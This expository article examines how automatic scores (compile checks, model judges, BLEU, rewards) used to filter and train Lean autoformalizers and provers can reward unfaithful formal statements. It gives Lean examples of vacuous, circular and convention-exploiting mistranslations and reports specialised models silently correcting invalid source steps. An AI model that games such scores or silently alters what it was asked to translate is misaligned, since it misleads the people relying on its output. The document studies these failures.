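# Goodhart's Law in Formalization Scores Used to Train and Select Automated Provers

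## Formal statements, proof checkers and the places where a score is used

Automated theorem provers are programs built to find mathematical proofs. Many are now language models that write proofs for a proof assistant, which is software with its own exact language for mathematics and a built-in proof checker. A prover cannot start until the theorem has been written in that language. For most training problems, another model, called an autoformalizer, does this translation. The proof checker checks the proof but does not compare the translated theorem with the original. Developers therefore score each translation automatically, and they keep, repair or reward the translations that score well. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Here the measure is the score, and the goal is a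 translation that means the same as the original.

### One theorem in two languages

For any two nonnegative real numbers, the square root of their product is at most half their sum. That sentence is an informal statement, a claim in ordinary mathematical language. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, write the same claim as a formal statement in Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the work on this subject:

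```
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The name after the keyword `theorem` has no effect on the meaning. Next, `(a b : ℝ)` introduces two real numbers as variables. The two hypotheses, `0 ≤ a` and `0 ≤ b`, are labelled `ha` and `hb` so that a proof can refer to them. The colon at the end of the first line separates the variables and hypotheses from the conclusion, which is the inequality. The proof belongs after `:=`, but here the placeholder `sorry` marks it as missing. Lean accepts `sorry` with a warning, so a developer can test whether a statement is well formed before anyone has tried to prove it.

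A well-formed statement obeys Lean's grammar and uses only names that its libraries define, chiefly the large community library Mathlib. Such a statement compiles. The test is fast and automatic, and a statement can pass it while meaning something quite different from what its writer intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

```
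∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false. In Lean the natural numbers ℕ include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample.

Because this translation is false, no prover will find a proof of it, and the mistake has a fair chance of being noticed. A wrong translation that happens to be true is harder to catch. If an autoformalizer added the hypothesis `(hab : a = b)` to the inequality above, both sides would equal a. The statement would compile, a prover would prove it in a line or two, and the checker would accept the proof, but the theorem about two arbitrary nonnegative numbers would remain unproved.

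### What the checker guarantees

Every expression in Lean has a type, roughly as 1 belongs to the natural numbers. Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has the right type (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, 2024). People and models usually write tactics rather than these expressions. Tactics are commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals until none remain, and Lean builds the expression from them. A small program called the kernel then checks the result. According to the official manual, the Lean Language Reference, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic does not endanger Lean's soundness.

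When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An import may contain a `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Lean treats each `sorry` as an extra axiom, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so an unfinished proof is easy to detect. The kernel has also had bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July 2026 fix for one that let malicious code obtain a "proof" of any theorem.

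None of this shows whether the statement is the intended one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter on how far to trust an accepted proof, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Its strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool rechecks the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual lists human error in the trusted file as a remaining risk.

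When Anthropic's model Claude produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a comparator, which confirmed that Claude's theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib. The comparison was informative because Mathlib, a library that human experts check, had a statement to compare with. A newly translated problem usually has no such reference, because the translation is its only formal version.

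Someone could read the translation instead. A Lean expert can do this in about a minute for a contest problem, which is practical for a hundred problems but not for a million. In research mathematics, even one statement can be hard to check, because its meaning depends on every definition underneath it. Buzzard, on Xena, cites a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. He also cites the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system proved in Lean from about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

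### From informal problems to a trained prover

Provers learn by attempting formal statements, but people have written far fewer of these than informal problems. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) made up for the shortage by using machine translation to turn informal problems into formal statements. Newer provers have since outperformed theirs, but the paper describes each stage of the pipeline and gives counts.

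The team began with 928,000 informal problems, most of them from Numina, a public collection of exam and competition mathematics. They trained two autoformalizers to get two styles of translation. One learned from existing pairs of informal and formal statements. The other learned from translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team collected 230,000 of these translations and kept the 170,000 that compiled, so an automatic check had already shaped the second autoformalizer's training data.

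Each autoformalizer wrote eight translations of every problem. A translation first had to compile with `sorry` in place of the proof. A language model, the judge, then read the problem and the translation and answered whether they matched ("Appropriate" or "Inappropriate"). The team ran the judge four times per translation and kept the translation if at least two of the answers were "Appropriate". The team then picked one of the remaining translations at random from each autoformalizer. This produced two formal statements for 760,000 problems and one for another 123,000, or 1.64 million statements in all. About 45,000 problems dropped out.

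Much of that yield comes from repeated attempts. A single translation by the first autoformalizer passed both tests 45.7% of the time, but at least one of its eight translations passed for 82.3% of problems. For the second autoformalizer, the rates were 76.4% and 95.8%. Some of the increase must come from good translations that turned up on a later attempt, but some may come from bad translations that the judge accepted on a more lenient reading. The pass rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

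The proving stage is a loop called expert iteration. An existing prover wrote 16 proofs for each statement, Lean checked them, and the team kept one correct proof for every statement solved. They trained a base model on these proofs to get a new prover, ran it on the collection again, and added its correct proofs to the training data. The number of machine-translated statements solved rose from 72,000 in the first round to about 916,000 by the eighth, though the pool of statements also grew more than tenfold. The resulting prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad problems, with 32 attempts at each. The best earlier open model solved 50.0%.

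Nothing in this loop compares a statement with its source again after the judge's verdict. A checked proof goes into the training data even if its statement is unfaithful, meaning that it makes a different claim from the informal problem. Unsolved statements contribute no proofs, so requiring a proof filters out false mistranslations such as Buzzard's version of Fermat. It doesn't filter out mistranslations that are true, and it favours them if the error made the problem easier.

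Lin and colleagues encountered a mistranslated problem in PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems. They first counted eight problems as solved, but reported seven after learning from the benchmark's creators that one of the eight had a wrong formal statement. Lean had accepted the proof of that statement, as it had the other seven proofs.

Translation has improved much since then. By October 2026, Armstrong (2026) had reported in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and his collaborators formalized the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, a major result on the equations of fluid flow, in roughly 48 hours with commercially available models. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, though mathematicians had expected the project to take years.

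Progress on faithful statements has been slower than progress on statements that compile. *Paper2Lean* (Liang, 2026) describes a system that turned 20 research papers into Lean projects. All 20 compiled with no placeholders left, but the corrected corpus still required human review and repairs to the meaning. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) reports semantic correctness on research-level material of 41.9% for the coding agent Claude Code, and 79.8% when it was given AIProver's tools. OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code, and *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the informal and formal versions did not match. Buzzard later counted, on Xena, about 38 of 290 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, so this is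 not evidence of a system gaming a score. But a reader who assumed that checked code verified the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

### Four uses of a score

Let $x$ be the informal source and $y$ a formal statement offered as its translation. Let $V(y) = 1$ if $y$ compiles and $0$ otherwise, and let $M(x,y) = 1$ if $y$ is faithful to $x$ and $0$ otherwise. The score $S(x,y)$ is the number an automatic measure assigns to the pair. A statement that does not compile makes no formal claim, so $M(x,y) = 1$ implies $V(y) = 1$. Buzzard's Fermat example shows that the converse is false.

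Programs compute $V$ and $S$, but none computes $M$ in general, so $S$ serves as a proxy for $M$. In Goedel-Prover, $S(x,y)$ is $V(y)$ multiplied by the share of the judge's four answers that are favourable. Developers use such scores at four points.

To filter data, the developer sets a threshold $t$ and keeps the pairs with $S(x,y) \ge t$. Goedel-Prover's threshold was one half. Other pipelines filter with different scores, and *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) lists quality ratings by models, tests for contradictory hypotheses and judgments of the whole statement. Filtering doesn't change the autoformalizer, but the prover learns from whatever passes the filter.

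When a score is used to choose among candidates, the autoformalizer writes $y_1, \dots, y_k$ for one source $x$, and the system returns the candidate with the highest $S(x, y_i)$. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) describes a method of this kind that combines a score for logical equivalence among the candidates with a score for consistency of meaning, using an adjustable weight. The score has no influence when $k = 1$, but its influence grows with $k$, and when $k = 100$ it determines which of a hundred attempts the system returns.

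A score can also guide repair, in which the autoformalizer sees why a translation failed and tries again. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its model two tools. The first returns the compiler's error messages. The second returns a verdict on consistency with a short explanation, and it passes a translation only if two judge models both approve. The model revises until both tools report success, so every translation that completes the process has a perfect score. The system produced 750,000 formal statements for others to train on. A repair loop gives the autoformalizer much more information about the judge than a filter does, because each explanation points to what the next version should change. The revision may correct the translation, or it may only remove what the judge objected to.

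**Rewarding a model in training.** Filtering and choosing are forms of selection: they pick among outputs and leave the model that wrote them unchanged. A reward alters the model. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, set the reward to 1 if a translation compiles and a judge finds it consistent with the source, and to 0 in every other case. Their training algorithm has the autoformalizer write a group of translations of the same problem and computes for each one an advantage,

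$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of translation $i$. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two translations in a group of eight earn the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the two has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58.

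This calculation does not use $M$. If one of the two successful translations is faithful and the judge accepted the other by mistake, both have the same advantage, and training reinforces both. *SemantEq* (2026) concludes that in any system that trains or filters with a judge, the quality of the judge limits the quality of the autoformalizer.

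## What it means for a formal statement to be faithful

A formal statement is faithful when it makes the same claim as its informal source. A usable definition of "the same claim" has to allow different wordings, because Lean usually offers several ways to write one theorem, while still excluding statements of a different theorem. For example, one author may write a finite collection as a `Finset`, Lean's type of finite sets, and another as a `Set` with a separate proof that it is finite.

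### Provable equivalence

One natural proposal starts from a correct translation $I$. It counts a formal statement $y$ as faithful if the theory $T$, here Lean with Mathlib, proves $y \leftrightarrow I$. This tolerates differences of notation. Unfortunately it tolerates nearly everything else too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, consider an autoformalizer that receives a sentence about odd numbers and returns one about primes:

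```
{n : ℕ | Odd n}.Infinite       -- there are infinitely many odd numbers
{n : ℕ | n.Prime}.Infinite     -- there are infinitely many primes
```

This is plainly a mistranslation. But both lines are theorems, and any two theorems are provably equivalent:

```
theorem any_two {P Q : Prop} (hp : P) (hq : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
  ⟨fun _ => hq, fun _ => hp⟩
```

This proof gets from `P` to `Q` by returning the proof of `Q` that it already has, without using `P`, and it gets from `Q` to `P` the same way. Because the content of the two statements plays no part, `0 = 0` is provably equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Likewise, `0 = 1` is provably equivalent to every statement that Lean can refute.

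Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to avoid relying on a single correct translation. For an informal statement $N$ they posit a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}_N$ over all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing $N$. A candidate $F$ is then $\varepsilon$-faithful if

$$\Pr_{I \sim \mathcal{D}_N}\left[\,T \vdash F \leftrightarrow I\,\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

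Using a distribution over accepted translations does not rule out unfaithful statements. If $T$ proves every accepted translation $I$, as it should when $N$ is a known theorem, then any provable $F$ is equivalent to all of them. The probability of equivalence is then 1, so $F$ is faithful with $\varepsilon = 0$. By this definition, the paper's leading example of an unfaithful statement, a trivially true corruption of the extreme value theorem, is perfectly faithful. The same problem affects the probe method that Mohammad and Sheikh build on the definition, which could not tell two theorems apart if its proof searches were unlimited.

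The fix is to restrict which proofs can establish the equivalence. Let $B$ be a weaker theory that cannot prove $I$, and require $B \vdash y \leftrightarrow I$. Then $B$ cannot prove $y$ either, since it could then use $y \to I$ to prove $I$, so the requirement excludes every trivially true $y$. In practice, $B$ might unfold definitions, rearrange logical connectives and apply a short list of elementary lemmas, but it could not use the theorem in question from Mathlib.

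$B$ should do little more than rewrite, because even a weak theory can make quite different theorems equivalent. In reverse mathematics, logicians compare theorems over a base theory too weak to prove them, and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is equivalent there to the convergence of bounded increasing sequences. But there is no sharp line between rewriting and proving. For an elementary source such as $(-1)a = -a$ in a ring, almost any useful $B$ already proves the statement, and the collapse returns.

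The equivalence test BEq approximates the restriction by bounding the proof search. According to *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), to do this it also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. That check blocks `any_two`, but on its own it would not block a proof that mentions its hypothesis only in a step it doesn't need.

### What competent readers would accept

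Restricted equivalence still needs a correct translation for comparison, and someone has to recognise that the translation is correct. This suggests defining a formal statement as faithful if competent readers accept it as a rendering of the source.

However, competent readers disagree about whether a translation is faithful. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers score the same Lean translations of university textbook statements. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of a random sample of statements. They agreed on only 69.6% to 74.6% of the translations that an AI judge had rejected, where difficult cases are more common.

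Some of these disagreements are about the standard for faithfulness rather than about facts. One source problem is to prove that the map $\varphi(x) = (x, 1)$ from a group $G$ to $G \times H$ is an injective homomorphism. The translation was `Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H)`. Mathlib's `MonoidHom.inl` is this map, packaged with a proof that it is a homomorphism, so the theorem itself asserts only injectivity. One reviewer gave the translation 10 out of 10. The others gave it 7 and 6, below the threshold of 9 for a faithful translation. Whether a property supplied by a type counts as stated depends on the standard and can't be checked in Lean.

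Other disagreements can be resolved. Lean checks showed that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, one of which lacked a hypothesis $a \le b$ and was false without it. The reviewers would presumably have changed their scores if they had seen a counterexample. Acceptance on a first reading is therefore evidence of faithfulness but can't define it. A better standard is whether readers would accept the formal statement after seeing what it implies.

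### False sources and silent correction

Sometimes the source is defective. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false as written or as missing context. An autoformalizer can translate such a statement literally or repair it. Someone who wants a theorem to prove would prefer the repair, but someone checking whether the source is right needs the literal version, because a repair hides the mistake.

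Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, take the literal side, since they have in mind the use of Lean to check the reasoning of language models step by step. If a step reads "$a > b$ and $b > c$, so $c > a$", its faithful translation is a false Lean statement. They divide the failures of a translation that compiles into three:

- Error induction: the source is valid and the formal statement is false.
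- Silent correction: the source is invalid and the formal statement is true.
- Semantic drift: source and translation are both right or both wrong, but they mean different things.

A prover can detect error induction and silent correction without a reference translation if we know whether the source was valid. To get both valid and invalid sources, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and a language model altered each step to make it invalid. A panel of three models judged that 97.8% of the altered steps were invalid. Eight systems translated the original and altered steps, and a prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. A failed search counts as no evidence, so a weak prover can only make the systems look better than they are.

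All four specialised autoformalizers turned many invalid steps into provable statements. Goedel's autoformalizer did this most often on the three harder datasets, though it was also the most reliable at keeping valid steps true. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors much less often.

Cornish and colleagues suspect that silent correction is a side effect of training specialised models to produce correct Lean. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it compares finished models that differ in size and much else. Part of the pattern among the specialised models may also come from how the silent correction rate is calculated. The rate divides by all altered steps, including those for which a system produced no usable Lean, so a system that often fails to produce any has fewer chances to correct an error. Goedel's autoformalizer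 failed least often of the four specialised models. But the general-purpose models also rarely failed, and they still corrected less, so fluency in Lean alone does not explain silent correction.

A good result on this benchmark means less than a bad one. Cornish and colleagues describe a translator that returns `0 = 0` for every valid source and `0 = 1` for every invalid one. It avoids both error induction and silent correction, and it satisfies provable equivalence wherever Lean can settle the question, but its output conveys only whether the source is valid.

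A workable definition is that a formal statement is faithful to a source if it matches some reading of that source, including any errors, that competent readers would accept after seeing its consequences. Establishing a match can involve unfolding definitions and elementary rearrangement, but not proving the theorem afresh. If a source has two defensible readings, $M(x,y)$ has no single value until someone chooses a reading, so a score that penalises either choice measures a preference between readings.

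### Kinds of unfaithful statement

In a pilot study of 400 outputs from one autoformalizer, Mohammad and Sheikh found that four kinds of change, among them altered quantifiers, hypotheses and types, accounted for 94% of the unfaithful statements. Most kinds can be shown on their example, the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded. Here is a faithful version for that case:

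```
theorem max_attained (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

Without `hne`, the hypothesis that the set is nonempty, the theorem is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point at which `f` could attain a value. Mohammad and Sheikh count that version as unfaithful, although the English sentence doesn't mention nonempty sets either. Readers supply the condition because they assume the author meant something true, so even a standard textbook sentence needs a charitable reading.

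A translation can also drop a hypothesis by changing a type. Another of Mohammad and Sheikh's source statements is "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", and the translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. They class this as a difference of convention that their probes cannot detect, but the monoid version is false. For example, a map from the natural numbers under addition to the natural numbers under maximum can send 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1. This map is a homomorphism, and only 0 goes to the identity, but 1 and 2 have the same image.

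An added hypothesis weakens the claim and can be very hard to spot. One of the translations that Zhang and colleagues examined assumed `HasSum b t`, which in Mathlib means that the terms $b_n$ sum to $t$ in any order. This looks like the assumption that the series $\sum b_n$ converges to $t$, but for real numbers it amounts to absolute convergence, which the source had not assumed. The formal theorem therefore does not cover series such as $1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \cdots$. Two AI judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation.

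Swapping the quantifiers in `max_attained` changes its conclusion to

```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The original asserts that one point `x` works for every `y`. In the formal statement, `x` may depend on `y`, so choosing `x = y` proves it without compactness or continuity. Provable equivalence does not rule out this kind of trivially true statement.

A conclusion may also become weaker without becoming trivial:

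```
∃ M, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ M
```

The theorem now states only that `f` is bounded above on `K`, not that `f` attains a maximum there. This weaker statement is true, and proving it still requires compactness, so the error would not show up as a suspiciously short proof. If the source came from a topology course, `max_attained` itself would be weaker than the source, because it covers only subsets of the real line.

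Weakening a hypothesis can strengthen a theorem enough to make it false. A topology exercise in Zhang and colleagues' collection gives two conditions under which an analytic function $g$ has a logarithm, meaning an analytic $G$ with $g = e^G$. The function must never be zero, and it must map every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The Lean version required only that some shrinkable loop exist at each image point. A constant loop always qualifies, so the loop condition had no effect. The Lean statement therefore implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for $g(z) = z$ on the plane without the origin.

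Vacuous statements have hypotheses that can never all hold. Cornish and colleagues found one when they altered a correct step about $3^x = 5$ by changing 45 to 51. Kimina, one of the specialised autoformalizers, made `x` a natural number. A simplified statement with the same defect is

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by
  sorry
```

No natural power of 3 equals 5, so `h` is impossible and any conclusion follows from it. Over the real numbers, `h` can hold, and then $3^{x+2}$ is $9 \times 5 = 45$, so the claim is false. Kimina had used the real numbers when the step contained the correct 45.

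A translation can also be unrelated to its source, like the line about primes above. The most common cases are cruder. Zhang and colleagues found tautologies, as well as statements that used `True` in place of a concept the model had not translated.

Library conventions cause the least visible changes, because every symbol looks right. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns conventional values where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an exercise on matrix groups. It starts from a nonempty set of real square matrices, all of one size, that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each, and it asks for a proof that the identity is also a member. In outline, the translation was

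```
theorem one_mem_of_closed {n : ℕ} (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty) (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0. The set $G = \{0\}$ therefore meets every hypothesis of the Lean version, since it is nonempty, $0 \cdot 0 = 0$, and $0^{-1} = 0$, but it does not contain the identity when $n \ge 1$. In the exercise, closure under inverses presupposes that the inverses exist. The Lean version is false because it omits that assumption. One AI judge gave the Lean version 10 and the other gave it 6, while the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

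A convention can equally make a hard claim trivial. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers from 6 up. The conjecture asks for two odd primes $p$ and $q$ with $p + q = n$. The misleading version asks for a difference of zero:

```
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0
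```

Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so `6 - 20` is `0`. The last clause therefore requires only that $p + q$ be at most $n$, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every target. All six kernel checks in the test accepted the proof. When Karazoupis evaluated the pair with exact integers, 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for 999,997 of 999,998 targets, all except 6. The kernels worked correctly, since the formal statement is true. A person designed this case as a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often autoformalizers make the same error.

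A prover would reject the matrix statement and accept the Goldbach one, though both come from a convention that someone writing informally would never think to mention.

### Is faithful translation harder than any computational problem?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that these errors reflect a limit on what any program can do. They call faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

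1. A textbook lists, by means of a program, all polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with integer coefficients in $k+1$ variables, where $k \ge 9$. For a particular $e$ it defines $n_e$ as the least natural number $n$ for which $p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.
2. The number $n_e$ may not exist. If $p_e$ is $x_1 + x_2 - n$, then every $n$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so no $n$ lacks one.
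3. If $n_e$ does not exist, the remark has no faithful translation, and a faithful autoformalizer must decline to translate it.
4. A trustworthy autoformalizer always answers, either with a faithful translation or with a refusal. Its answers would therefore reveal, for every $e$, whether $n_e$ exists.
5. No program can determine this for every $e$, even with access to a perfect solver for the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops on a given input.
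6. More complicated definitions of the same type raise the difficulty further, without limit.

Premise 5 uses the result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. For every computer program, the list contains a polynomial that has a solution at $n$ exactly when the program halts on input $n$. For that polynomial, $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding whether such an input exists is strictly harder than the halting problem. For premise 6, Bastounis and colleagues replace "no solution" with conditions that alternate more often between "for every" and "there exists". Each alternation adds a level of difficulty, and no finite level covers all of these conditions. In their summary, "any computational problem" means any problem at a finite level.

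The mathematics in these two premises is sound. The weak point is premise 3. Consider this translation, in which `B_e n` means that $p_e$ has no solution at $n$:

```
∃ m : ℕ, IsLeast {n | B_e n} m ∧
  ∀ r : ℚ, r = 1 / (m + 1) → (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1
```

The statement asserts that the least number exists and that the identity holds for the corresponding $r$. A program can write it down for any $e$ by substitution, without knowing whether the number exists. If the number does not exist, the statement is false, as the translation of a defective remark should be under the standard of Cornish and colleagues. This moves the undecidable part from the translation to the proof, where everyone already expected it.

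Bastounis and colleagues could reply that a remark about a nonexistent number is meaningless rather than false, so translating it as a false statement changes its meaning. In a well-known philosophical dispute over such remarks, Bertrand Russell held that "The present King of France is bald" is false, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false because nobody fits the description. The hardness result depends on something like Strawson's view, and on a rule that a faithful translator must detect in advance every description that nothing fits.

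The paper's practical warning holds despite the objection. A system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts one with a proof can stop at a mistranslation. For the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$, it can define $n_e$ with `sInf`, Mathlib's function for the least element of a set, which returns 0 when a set of natural numbers is empty. This gives $n_e$ a value where the source leaves it undefined. Then $r_e$ becomes 1, the identity holds, and Lean accepts the whole file.

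The theorem is of little use for estimating error rates. It rules out a program that is right about every member of an infinite family and never answers "I don't know". It allows one that is right about nearly every statement people write, and human translators face the same limit. The evidence on actual error rates is mixed. In spring 2026 Meta announced Lean versions of 26 textbooks. Its paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but in a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, a Lean user who checked that book reported that none was accurate. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that an AI judge had rejected, and attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors. They did not review the translations that the judge accepted. None of the errors reported in either case depends on an undecidable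 question about polynomials.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The paper's main practical case is OpenAI's announcement on September 8, 2026, that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The theorem in OpenAI's written paper concerns a fluid that starts at rest. For every positive viscosity, some smooth force confined to a bounded region makes the fluid's top speed grow without limit as time approaches 1, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. Quanta Magazine reported that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

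Whether the final Lean theorem makes this claim is a separate question from whether the Lean proof follows the argument in the written paper. The examples from Bastounis and colleagues concern only whether the proofs match.

In one lemma, the written paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function by the first $m+4$ derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs $m+5$, because the two proofs make an infinite series converge in slightly different ways. Elsewhere, the written paper bounds a pressure term using only $B_R$, while the Lean bound also involves a second quantity, $A_R$, and follows from a different argument.

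These mismatches matter to anyone who wants to rely on the written lemmas. Lean has not checked the version with four derivatives. But Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. If the final theorem is stated correctly, the kernel's acceptance establishes it whatever route the Lean proof takes, so a weaker lemma does no harm if it is strong enough for the next step.

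In a smaller experiment in the same paper, GPT-6 Astra received a true claim about a cubic polynomial and a wrong proof, which used the factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model silently corrected the factors and returned a correct proof. This would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the original argument worked, but the Lean proof still establishes the claim about the polynomial.

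The statement needs a separate check for correctness, and the history of the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that this check is worth making. In January 2026, a participant on Lean Zulip (2026), the chat forum of Lean's users, examined an earlier public Lean version of the problem and thought it was wrong. A separate version, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, documents the choices involved in such a statement. For example, the official problem imposes the equations from time 0 onward, so the time derivative has to be defined relative to times $t \ge 0$. A mistake in a choice like this could change the theorem, and inspecting the lemmas would not reveal it.

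Lemmas used as training data matter in their own right. Suppose a developer trains an autoformalizer on pairs that match each lemma in the paper with its Lean counterpart. The version with five derivatives was harmless as a step towards the theorem, but in this dataset it is a weakened statement presented as a correct translation, with a proof that Lean has accepted.

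## What each formalization score measures and what it misses

Each formalization score stands in for faithfulness by testing something related to it, such as whether a statement compiles or whether a language model approves of it. Two error rates describe how well the substitute works. The false acceptance rate $m$ is the share of unfaithful statements that pass, and the false rejection rate $f$ is the share of faithful statements that fail. Papers more often give recall, which is $1-f$, and precision, the share of passing statements that are faithful. If a share $e$ of an autoformalizer's statements are unfaithful, then

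$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-e)(1-f)}{(1-e)(1-f)+em}.$$

Precision therefore depends on the autoformalizer as well as on the test. With $m = f = 10\%$, precision is 99% if one statement in ten is unfaithful and 50% if nine in ten are.

### Compiling and having a proof

Compile rate is the extreme case. Among statements that compile, the test passes everything, so $f = 0$, $m = 1$ and the precision is $1-e$. The test detects none of the changes of meaning described so far.

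Requiring a proof as well removes false statements, but many of those that remain can still be unfaithful to the original problem. *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 178 problems at postgraduate and research level and required both a formal statement and a proof for each. Two mathematicians then read the outputs from six agent configurations that were accepted by Lean, and found only 43 of 242 statements (17.8%) faithful.

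An extreme way to make a statement provable is to assume its conclusion. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, show an example from the Kimina autoformalizer. The source gives an equation for the sums of a sequence and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms differ by a constant. Without the equation, the translation was

```
theorem circular (a : ℕ → ℝ)
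    (ha : ∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d) :
    ∃ d, ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n + d := ha
```

The hypothesis `ha` is the whole proof. Requiring a proof can also wrongly reject a faithful translation of a difficult problem, because provers fail on hard theorems, while accepting a circular translation of the same problem.

### Resemblance to a reference translation

If a correct translation already exists, the cheapest comparison is textual. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many short sequences of symbols a candidate shares with the reference:

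$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-symbol sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference.

BLEU can rank a mistranslation far above a correct formalization, as the conclusion of the extreme value theorem shows. The faithful version, used here as the reference, is `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`, which has 15 symbols counting commas. Swapping the quantifiers makes the statement trivial but preserves all 15 symbols, 13 of 14 adjacent pairs, 11 of 13 triples and 9 of 12 quadruples, for a BLEU score of 0.88. Renaming `x` and `y` to `c` and `z` doesn't change the meaning, but it lowers the four shares to 11/15, 7/14, 4/13 and 2/12, and the score to 0.37.

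This also happens in practice. On the *ShadowBench* outputs, BLEU accepted 67.4% of the faithful statements, but only 23.4% of the statements it accepted were faithful, barely above the 17.8% that comes from accepting everything.

### A trained alignment model

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FormalAlign*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to compare a formal statement with the informal source directly. Its score is the average of a certainty and a similarity:

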